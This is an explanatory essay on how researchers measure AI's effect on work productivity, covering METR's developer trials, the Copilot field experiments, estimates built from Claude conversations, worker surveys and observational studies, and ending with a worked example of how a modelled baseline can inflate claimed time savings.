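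A trial with three arms can measure the marginal effect and, as closely as today's conditions allow, the total effect. In the machine-fault example, one arm would have the internet with AI blocked (25% success), another the earlier model (50%) and the last the new model (60%). The total effect would be easy to detect, but detecting the 10-point difference between the two models would still require about 420 people in each of their arms.

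## What have randomised trials of AI at work found?

Randomised trials of AI at work seem to contradict each other. Experienced programmers in one trial took 19% longer when they could use AI, while programmers in another completed 26% more tasks. Many participants in these trials also already rely on AI, and some refuse to work without it, a difficulty that Hong's laboratory trial mostly avoided.

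### A slowdown among experienced programmers

The 16 programmers in the METR trial by Becker and colleagues knew their software projects unusually well, having contributed to them for an average of five years. The average project was ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. One of the programmers, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. The trial ran from February to June 2025. When the programmers were allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. They were also free not to use it, so the trial measured the effect of access to AI, as an intention-to-treat analysis does.

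The programmers completed 136 tasks with access to AI and 110 without it. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but random assignment had given the AI condition slightly harder tasks. Before each task was assigned, the programmers predicted how long it would take without AI. Their predictions averaged 116 minutes for tasks later assigned to the AI condition and 106 minutes for the rest. If actual times are proportional to predicted times, adjusting for this difference gives 1.34 / (116 / 106) = 1.22, a slowdown of about 22%.

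Becker and colleagues made the adjustment more carefully with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the predicted time without AI. The regression estimates α, β and δ from the data, and ε is the variation they leave unexplained. Because of the logarithms, a 20% delay counts the same on a short task as on a long one. The proportional change in time with AI is e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.175, which gives 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

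That interval is wide, and its lower limit is close to zero. It became somewhat wider when the researchers also allowed for the possibility of having recruited different programmers. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that AI slowed these programmers down, though it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

The slowdown does not seem to come from the way the researchers measured time. The programmers reported their own times, but on tasks with usable screen recordings, those times gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings gave 25%. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review by the end of the trial, so the researchers had to estimate how long the final corrections would take. Extreme assumptions in either direction still produced slowdowns of 14% and 23%. The researchers found AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings where it was forbidden.

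Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. AI slowed programmers more on the kinds of task they knew best. The models did worse on large, complicated projects and lacked the undocumented knowledge that long-standing contributors have. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. They also overestimated how much AI helped, which may have led them to use it when they would have been faster alone. The researchers call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

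Becker and colleagues warn that their result does not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. They also expected that better models could speed up even the programmers in their trial, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

### Why the programmers thought they were faster

The programmers predicted before the trial that AI would save them time, and afterwards they believed that it had. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table shows what each answer would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

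| | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The programmers knew roughly how long their tasks had taken, since the measured slowdown is based on times they reported themselves. But they could not observe how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. A programmer who spent 119 minutes on a task and believed that AI had saved 20% must have thought it would take 119 / 0.80 = 149 minutes without AI. The trial's estimate is 100 minutes. The programmers' modelled baseline was therefore about 50% too high, which made a 19% slowdown look like a 20% saving.

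Although they were wrong about the average effect of AI, their forecasts correlated fairly well with the times that tasks actually took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could also tell, to some extent, where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks for which they had predicted the largest savings.

Nobody has fully explained the gap between the programmers' beliefs about their speed and the measured results. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, says in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not settle the question. People may judge speed partly by effort. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. Some said the work felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Others noticed no difference in effort, so this explanation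 remains a guess.

### Random offers of Copilot at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023 to help decide how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each programmer completed per week. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and the researchers treated each one as a completed task.

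Programmers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 6% to 46%.

The companies randomly chose whom to offer Copilot to but did not require anyone to use it, and many people ignored the offer. Microsoft emailed about half of its 1,746 participants in September 2022, and 8.5% of those emailed signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders the following February raised the figure to 42.5%. In April, Microsoft ended the experiment early because people in the control group were asking for Copilot. At the manufacturer, everyone got access within about six weeks, and only the order was randomised.

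In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, people randomly offered Copilot completed 3.9% more tasks than people who were not, with a standard error of 3.8. Dividing this by the difference in use between the arms, to correct for non-use as explained earlier, gives a 22.2% gain among people who used Copilot because of the offer. The same division raises the standard error to 22.0. The two estimates imply that use differed by only about 18 percentage points on average over those weeks (3.9 / 22.2 = 0.18).

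For the headline figure, Cui and colleagues used a longer period and gave more weight to weeks in which the arms differed more in their use of Copilot, such as those in March 2023. They then averaged the three companies' estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

| Company | Gain among users | Standard error | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
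| Accenture | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| All three | 26.1% | 10.3 | 100% |

The headline result therefore mostly reflects Microsoft. The manufacturer supplied more than 60% of the programmers but only 6% of the weight, because its two groups had different access only briefly.

The margin is wide partly because take-up was low and partly because programmers' weekly output varies so much. Before the experiment, programmers in Microsoft's control arm completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in most weeks a typical programmer completed none. A 27% gain on 0.86 is about one extra pull request every four weeks, which is hard to detect against that much variation.

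The evidence of a gain also depends on the weighting. Across Microsoft and Accenture, before the control arms got access, the intention-to-treat effect was 4.66% with a standard error of 3.56. The corresponding estimate for users, without the weighting, was 20% with a standard error of 14. Both confidence intervals include zero. The weighting is sensible, because weeks in which both arms use Copilot equally provide little information about its effect. But the researchers registered the study only after the experiments, so readers can't check whether they planned the method before seeing the results.

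Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of participants. The estimated effect was a 39% fall in completed tasks, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues left this experiment out of their headline estimate because they had no data on who used Copilot, but they report that including it would lower the average gain to 21%.

Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect without relying on random assignment. They compared how each person's output changed after adopting Copilot, for whatever reason, with the change among people who had not adopted it. This method gave a gain of 8% at Microsoft, where the experiment gave 27%, and 53% at Accenture, where the experiment gave 18%. Averaged over the three companies, it gave 6% with a standard error of 1.7. That looks much more precise than the experimental result, but the standard error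 does not account for any bias from people choosing when to adopt. The two methods also average over somewhat different people, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in Copilot's effect between those groups.

### Less time on email

Other workers' output is harder to count than programmers'. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 people at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot. This product is separate from the Copilot coding tool, and it summarises emails, drafts documents and takes notes in meetings. The experiment took place between September 2023 and October 2024, with six months of random assignment at each firm. The researchers measured behaviour using activity logs from Microsoft's software.

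Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.7 hours. They had previously averaged 11.7 hours. They replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have handled a similar amount of email in less time. Their time in meetings did not change significantly, although they used Copilot there more than anywhere else. They also did not complete significantly more documents.

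Dillon and colleagues also estimate that people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31% of their email time. They assume that anyone who used it less often saved nothing. If lighter users also saved time, the figure is too high, because their savings are attributed to the regular users. The estimate of 1.3 hours doesn't depend on this assumption.

The experiment can't show whether anyone became more productive. The researchers acknowledge that they gave up a clear measure of productivity in order to study a wide range of workers. The logs don't record what people wrote or what they did with the time they saved. The value to the employer of an hour saved on email depends on whether the worker spent it on more valuable work or on a longer break. The timing may also explain why meetings did not change. Typically only about 12% of a worker's close colleagues had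 Copilot, and shortening a meeting, unlike answering email faster, depends on the other people involved.

### How the results can all be true

Cui and colleagues found a 26% gain, whereas Becker found that programmers took 19% longer per task, which means they completed 16% fewer tasks per hour. The two teams studied different things, which may explain why their results seem opposed.

One difference between the trials is the participants' experience. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues estimated a gain of 39% for programmers who had been at the company for less than the median time (between two and four years) and 13% for those who had been there longer. The programmers in Becker's trial had five years' experience of their own projects, so a smaller benefit would fit this pattern. The pattern is uncertain, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five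 if tenure made no difference (P = 0.21).

The effect of AI also depends on the type of task. Becker and colleagues contrast their results with a laboratory experiment in which programmers built a very basic web server and AI cut the time by more than half. That task required no knowledge of an existing project, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

The trial with the newer and more capable models had the worse result, so the dates alone can't explain the conflict. The tools also worked differently. In 2022, Copilot suggested code that a programmer could accept or ignore while typing. Cursor could also edit several files at once in response to a written request, which gave the programmer more to check and undo when the edits were wrong.

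The difference in what the trials measured may matter most. Becker and colleagues fixed each task in advance and measured how long it took, whereas Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which AI can raise if people split their work into smaller pieces. In Becker's trial, programmers using AI took longer on tasks but wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task. That increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.16), but counting lines of code could have suggested a gain even though the work took longer.

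A larger study without random assignment found a similar split. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton examined records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, which can carry out multi-step coding tasks with little supervision, pull requests rose by 23%. The rate at which teams closed tasks did not change significantly, and submitted pull requests took 49% longer to be added to the product. Other changes at the companies could have contributed, but the figures suggest that more pull requests do not always mean more finished work. Cui and colleagues found no sign that quality fell at Microsoft, but at Accenture the success rate for assembling code into a working program was 17% lower among Copilot users.

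Cui's 26% is the effect on people who used Copilot because they were offered it, whereas Becker's 19% covers every task on which programmers were allowed to use AI. Cui's intention-to-treat effect of 4.66% is a better comparison with Becker's result for an employer who wants to know what happens when it offers a tool to everyone, although take-up has grown since 2023.

### When programmers won't work without AI

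METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. It recruited 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The design was largely the same, but by then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
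| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point towards a saving, but both intervals include zero. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objects to posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Those posts cited the more favourable of two uncertain estimates and left out METR's conclusion that its data were unreliable.

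The returning programmers' result differs from the first trial's by more than chance would usually produce. If the two estimates were independent, AI's effect on time would have improved by about 31%, with an interval from 5% to 50%. But six of the original 16 programmers are missing from the second trial, and those who returned may not be typical. Partly because of what participants said in interviews, METR believes that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

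The main problem arose before randomisation, when more programmers than in the first trial declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Becker and colleagues had raised this possibility about the first trial, and one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join another for that reason. If the people who decline are those whom AI helps most, the trial measures its effect only on everyone else.

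In surveys, between 30% and 50% of the programmers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 10 minutes on each of six tasks and 60 minutes on each of the other four, or 30% of her time overall. If she withholds three of those four from the trial, AI saves only 120 of the remaining 700 minutes, or 17%. The tasks she submits are still assigned at random, so the estimate is correct on average for those seven, but it is little more than half the true figure for all ten. The bias in METR's trial may be smaller, because only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to have dropped out in this way.

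METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. High pay can persuade people to do work they find slow and tedious without AI, so the cut probably discouraged the keenest AI users in particular. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but it can't separate the two effects because the tools were changing when it cut the pay.

Other problems arose after randomisation, and these can undermine the comparison between conditions. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, those that remain in the control condition are unusually short, which makes AI look slower than it is. Some programmers also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time were not always done equally well.

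Agents made it hard to measure how long a task takes. A programmer might give an agent a task, work on something else for 40 minutes and then spend 20 minutes checking the result. She could reasonably record 20 minutes or 60. If she records 60, the trial counts her 40 minutes of other work as time spent on the AI-assisted task. The problem gets worse when someone runs several agents at once.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up these programmers. This conclusion depends on people being right about where AI helps. Programmers who refuse to work without AI expect a large benefit, but they may be mistaken. In the first trial, participants believed that AI had cut their time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%.

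Still, programmers only need to be right about which tasks benefit more than others, and there is evidence that they are. In the first trial, AI slowed programmers least on the tasks where they expected it to help most. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a similar pattern in the second trial, with a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where programmers had predicted a substantial saving. If the withheld tasks resemble those with a substantial predicted saving, leaving them out lowers the estimate. The same analysis gives a 25% speed-up for the programmer who benefited most, but the highest of 57 individual results is probably inflated by chance. METR is therefore probably right about the direction of the bias, but nobody can calculate its size without data on the withheld tasks.

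### Designs that might still work

METR listed six options for future research, three of which would keep random assignment. The first is to run shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly pay more, since people may accept a few days without AI even if they would refuse several months. This would reduce refusals but leave less time to observe how people reorganise their work around AI.

Another option is to give every programmer the same fixed tasks, so that nobody can withhold the ones on which AI helps most. But the programmers would no longer be doing their own work on code they know, which was the main strength of the first trial.

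METR could also assign each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. People would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, because they could have to do every task without AI. The comparison would also become less precise, since nobody would work in both conditions.

Researchers could avoid most refusals by giving the control arm an earlier AI tool, but the trial would then measure only what the newer tool adds.

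Companies may be even less willing than individuals to run a control arm without AI. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers at the company said how much they would give up to keep leading coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are opinions about a counterfactual, so they could be as mistaken as those of Becker's programmers. But managers who believe them would expect to lose a great deal by running a three-month trial.

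METR's other three options were observational data, questionnaires and tests of what AI agents can do by themselves. METR (2026) has since published a survey of how much technical workers think AI adds to the value of their work, but treats the results with caution. One of its researchers, Kwa (2026), used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to model the effect of coding agents there, and reached a conclusion that others at METR dispute. Neither project had a randomly assigned control group.

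## How are AI benefits estimated when nobody is randomised?

Researchers who can't run a trial estimate the benefits of AI from chat records, questionnaires, output data or government registers. These sources are cheaper and faster to use than a trial and cover more kinds of work. Most of the trials described so far studied one occupation or a few set tasks, whereas a large sample of chatbot conversations includes work as varied as fixing software and pricing a menu. Company records can also follow people for years, which matters if the benefits grow as people learn to use AI. METR calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to randomised trials. It adds that trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because working without it will take participants more extra effort.

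### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, used Anthropic's Claude model to supply the missing figure. They took 100,000 anonymised conversations from Claude.ai, the chatbot's website. Claude read each transcript and estimated how many hours a competent professional would need for the same work, given the necessary skills, background information and tools. It also estimated how many minutes the user had spent on the work with AI, including time to read replies, think, type and check the results. The saving is then

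saving = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI).

In the most extreme case, Claude estimated that a curriculum-planning task would take 4.5 hours without AI and that users had finished it in 11 minutes. This gives a saving of 1 − 11/270 = 96%, although nobody timed the work with or without AI.

The researchers matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US database of what people in each occupation do, and took the median estimates for each task. By these estimates, the work would have taken an average of about 1.4 hours without AI and, at average wages, cost about $55 per conversation. AI cut the time by about 80%, with savings ranging from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

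### From one task to the whole economy

To estimate what these savings would mean for the US economy, Tamkin and McCrory added up the gains on every task, giving more weight to tasks that account for more of the nation's wages:

G = Σ_j w_j Σ_k s_jk ln(T0_k / T1_k)

T0 is the time that task k takes without AI, and T1 is the time it takes with AI. The share of occupation j's working time spent on the task is s, and the occupation's share of all US wages is w. The wage shares come from government statistics. Claude also estimated the time shares, for example that programmers spend 23% of their working time writing and maintaining code. Tasks that didn't appear in the conversations count as having no gain.

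If AI saved 80% of the time programmers spend writing code, they would do that task five times as fast, and it would contribute 0.23 × ln 5 = 0.37 to the programmers' total. If programmers earned 1% of all wages, this would add 0.0037 to the total for the economy.

The weights come from Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, in a competitive economy without distortions, a productivity gain in one activity raises overall productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. This is an approximation that works best for small changes, so it is less accurate for a fivefold speed-up.

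Tamkin and McCrory estimated that AI would raise annual growth in labour productivity, or output per worker, by 1.8 percentage points if the whole US economy adopted it over ten years and the models did not improve. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, so growth would roughly double. Multiplying the 1.8 points by labour's share of income (0.6) gives a rise of 1.1 points a year in total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The labour productivity figure is larger because the method assumes that companies will also invest more.

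Over ten years, the gain adds up to about 0.18 log points. AI would produce the same gain by making 11% of paid work five times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged, since 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18. Software developers account for 19% of the gain. Tamkin and McCrory present the figure as an exercise based on current use, not as a prediction.

### Checking the estimates against recorded times

The researchers tested Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI by rewording the question and running each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The answers to different wordings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. The estimates are therefore stable, though a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording.

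They also compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects, for which the developers had made their own estimates.

| Who estimated | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for ranking tasks from short to long, but the gap is wider on the logarithmic scale. Squaring the correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in recorded times and Claude's for about 21%. Claude had less information, because it saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code.

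Claude overestimated how long short tasks take, underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall. The test covered only software tasks and only the time they take without AI. The study reports no such check on its estimates of time with AI, which are also needed to calculate each saving.

Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they can't see what users do after a conversation ends, such as correcting Claude's work, so their estimated savings are probably somewhat too high. Users may also bring Claude the tasks on which they expect it to help most, and its work may be worse than a professional's. The estimate would be higher if it included the effort of hiring a professional and explaining the job, or the effects of better models, reorganised companies and faster scientific research.

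METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) also estimated savings from transcripts, using the coding sessions of seven METR technical staff. AI appeared to speed up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The author considers this a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain, because someone who does certain tasks ten times as fast probably doesn't create ten times as much value.

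### What happened when Anthropic allowed for failure

The first study counted the time saved on a task whether or not Claude had done it properly. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* with an adjustment for success. They used a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Claude itself judged how often it had succeeded. On Claude.ai, its success rate was 70% for tasks requiring less than a high-school education and 66% for college-level tasks. In the API data, its success rate fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on those that would take five hours or more.

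The researchers multiplied the natural logarithm of each task's speedup by the task's success rate. If AI makes a task five times as fast but succeeds 67% of the time, the adjusted gain is 0.67 × 1.61 = 1.08, equivalent to making the task about three times as fast. This adjustment cut the economy-wide estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 based on Claude.ai, or 1.0 based on the API.

Even this adjustment may be too small. If the user has to do the whole task by hand whenever Claude fails, the average time is 20% of the original for the attempt with AI, plus 33% for redoing the failures. The total is 53% of the original time, a speedup of only 1.9 times. Appel and colleagues' adjustment makes more sense if Claude can do some parts of a task and people use it only for those.

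They also varied an assumption about how far the tasks in a job can substitute for one another. Suppose a programmer spends 23% of her week writing code, and AI saves 80% of that time. If she keeps the same mix of work, each unit of output takes 18% less time, so she can produce about 23% more. The original formula gives 45% more (e^0.37 = 1.45). It assumes that she still spends 23% of her week on code and writes five times as much of it, and that the additional code can partly substitute for meetings, testing and other work that AI hasn't sped up.

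Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace another. The original formula sets it at 1. In the formula that Appel and colleagues use, a value of 0.5 gives the same answer as keeping the mix of work fixed.

| Assumptions | Added growth in labour productivity (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
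| Adjusted for success | 1.2 (Claude.ai) or 1.0 (API) |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, adjusted for success | 0.8 (Claude.ai) or 0.6 (API) |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method with rare tasks included | About 5 |

The decision about rare tasks changes the estimate more than any other. A larger sample contains more of them, and the researchers had to decide how common a task must be for its speed-up to count. They set the minimum at 200 conversations in a million because this reproduced the earlier result of 1.8, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. A minimum of 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5.

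Their threshold is close to the one in the first study, which left out tasks with fewer than 15 conversations in 100,000 to protect privacy. Neither study shows where the threshold should be. Excluding rare tasks leaves out some real gains, but including them means assuming that a handful of conversations can show how much time AI would save everyone who does the task.

### Asking the workers

Workers can report what they did after closing the chatbot, which a transcript doesn't show. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. Anthropic considers these answers roughly consistent with the 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer when it adopted Claude Code, its coding agent.

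A self-report is accurate only if people can judge what they would have achieved without AI, which Becker's programmers could not do. The survey results apply to the rest of the company only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Anthropic acknowledges problems with both assumptions. The answers were not anonymous, and employees may have wanted to speak well of their company's product. They also had to remember how they worked a year earlier. Of the 207 people the researchers contacted directly, 31% replied, and those with strong opinions may have been the most likely to reply.

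The respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was on tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as building small tools and tidying old code. Asking how long these tasks would have taken by hand can be misleading, because nobody would have spent that time on them.

METR tried to deal with this problem by asking about value as well as speed when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about the value of respondents' work in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

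AI can speed up work by much more than it raises the work's value. Suppose an academic spends 10% of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so measured by time, AI makes her 3.9 times as fast. But if the website does little for her research, and she would never have built it by hand, the value of her week's work has hardly changed.

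METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It designed two questions about value to produce equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. Its own staff, who knew about the errors in Becker's trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see finished work from only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

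### Comparing output before and after

Researchers can use company records to measure output without relying on anyone's opinion. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

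In the first four months of 2025, developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to AI.

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI, then adjusted for changes in output over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. If this applied to the average developer, output without AI would have been about 44.3 / 1.46 = 30 pull requests a month, rather than the 21.2 assumed in the simple comparison. The simple comparison would then be counting some growth that had other causes as a benefit of AI.

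Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The later gain is harder to attribute to AI, because developers who produce more code for any reason also accumulate more AI-written code. The preferred comparison of He and colleagues, summarised as a single average, gave a gain of 22%. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who hadn't adopted yet, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%. Neither of these was significant at the 0.05 level, though He and colleagues argue that the two methods understate a gain that grows over time.

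All these estimates assume parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the adopters' output would have changed in step with that of the colleagues they are compared with. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it, because a developer might have started using AI and resolved to work harder in the same month. AI users may also have affected their colleagues' output. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and if this left non-users with less time to write code, the comparison exaggerates the gain.

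Because the company had made pull requests its target, developers might also have split their work into smaller pieces to increase the count. He and colleagues found little sign of this, as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Additional working days account for at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests.

These checks can't show what the new code was worth. The increase came with higher spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person also fell, from 89% to 68%, as the company relied more on automated review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

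He and colleagues consider their estimate closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise was not statistically significant. This difference fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found on mature projects.

The average effect of adoption reached a doubling only after nine months of use, and most companies would not withhold AI from a control group for that long.

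### Comparing users with similar non-users

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used a similar comparison to study the effect of chatbots on Danish workers. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that were highly exposed to AI, and linked the answers to monthly government records up to December 2024. Their method, difference-in-differences, calculates

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before).

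Suppose that chatbot users' average monthly pay rises from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner while non-users' pay rises from 36,000 to 37,900. Comparing users' pay before and after would suggest a gain of 2,000 kroner, and comparing users with non-users at the end would suggest 4,100. Difference-in-differences removes both the initial 4,000-kroner gap and the 1,900-kroner rise that non-users also received, leaving an estimated effect of 100 kroner.

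Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or working hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for heavy users, early adopters and workers who reported large gains.

The comparison again relies on parallel trends. It would understate any benefit if the people who took up chatbots were already heading for slower pay growth than their colleagues, and overstate it if they were heading for faster growth. In an earlier version of the research, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard also used differences between employers' chatbot policies, so that the comparison depended less on workers' own choices. This helps only if pay would otherwise have followed the same path at workplaces with different policies.

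The study measured pay and hours, not output. A worker can become more productive without earning more, at least for a while, and the 2025 version attributes the result partly to the weak link between productivity gains and wages. It puts the average time saving from chatbots at 3% of all working time, whereas the 80% saving that Tamkin and McCrory reported applies only to tasks that people brought to Claude. The two figures can be consistent. If those tasks would otherwise have filled 4% of the working week, an 80% saving on them would reduce total working time by about 3%. The Danish data also end in 2024, before the models in Tamkin and McCrory's study existed.

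## How can a modelled baseline inflate the benefit?

Suppose an analyst finishes 100 tasks with an AI assistant in 18 minutes each, and her company estimates that each would have taken 90 minutes without it. The company reports a saving of 100 × (90 − 18) = 7,200 minutes, or 120 hours. Nobody timed her without the AI, so the 90 minutes is a modelled baseline, like the times that Tamkin and McCrory asked Claude to estimate. Four corrections reduce the saving to less than 16 hours.

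| Correction | Calculation in minutes | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 100 × (90 − 18) | 120 |
| Remove 30 tasks nobody would otherwise have done | 70 × (90 − 18) | 84 |
| Use the 60 minutes she would really have needed | 70 × (60 − 18) | 49 |
| Add 20 minutes of checking per task | 70 × (60 − 18 − 20) | 25.7 |
| Redo 10 failed tasks by hand | 70 × 22 − 10 × 60 | 15.7 |

Thirty of the tasks were extras, such as summaries of old reports, that she did only because the AI made them easy. AI can save time on a task only if someone would otherwise have spent time on it, so it saved her no time on these thirty.

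The company got its 90-minute estimate by asking how long a competent professional would need. The analyst would have needed 60 minutes because she knows her own files. The estimate is therefore 50% too high, about the same error that the programmers in Becker's study made when they judged their own speed.

The 18 minutes covers only her time with the AI. She spent another 20 minutes per task checking the results. Ten of the 70 results were unusable, so she did those tasks again by hand. The time she spent on the failed attempts still counts. If she could have salvaged part of the failed work, the correction for redoing those tasks would be smaller.

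She therefore spent 54.3 hours on work that would have taken 70 by hand, a saving of 22% rather than the 80% the company claimed. Even the 22% saving would disappear if she needed 34 minutes to check each task instead of 20.

The order of the corrections changes the size of each one but not the final figure. Removing the extra tasks first takes away 36 hours, because the company had credited each of them with 72 minutes. Removing them last would take away only 11 hours, because each task would by then be worth 22 minutes. The table therefore doesn't show that the extra tasks caused most of the exaggeration.

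### What the extra tasks are worth

The 30 extra tasks may be valuable even though they saved no time. At 38 minutes each, including checking, they took the analyst 19 hours. This brought her total with AI to 73.3 hours, compared with the 70 hours she would have worked without it, so she completed 30 more tasks in about three extra hours.

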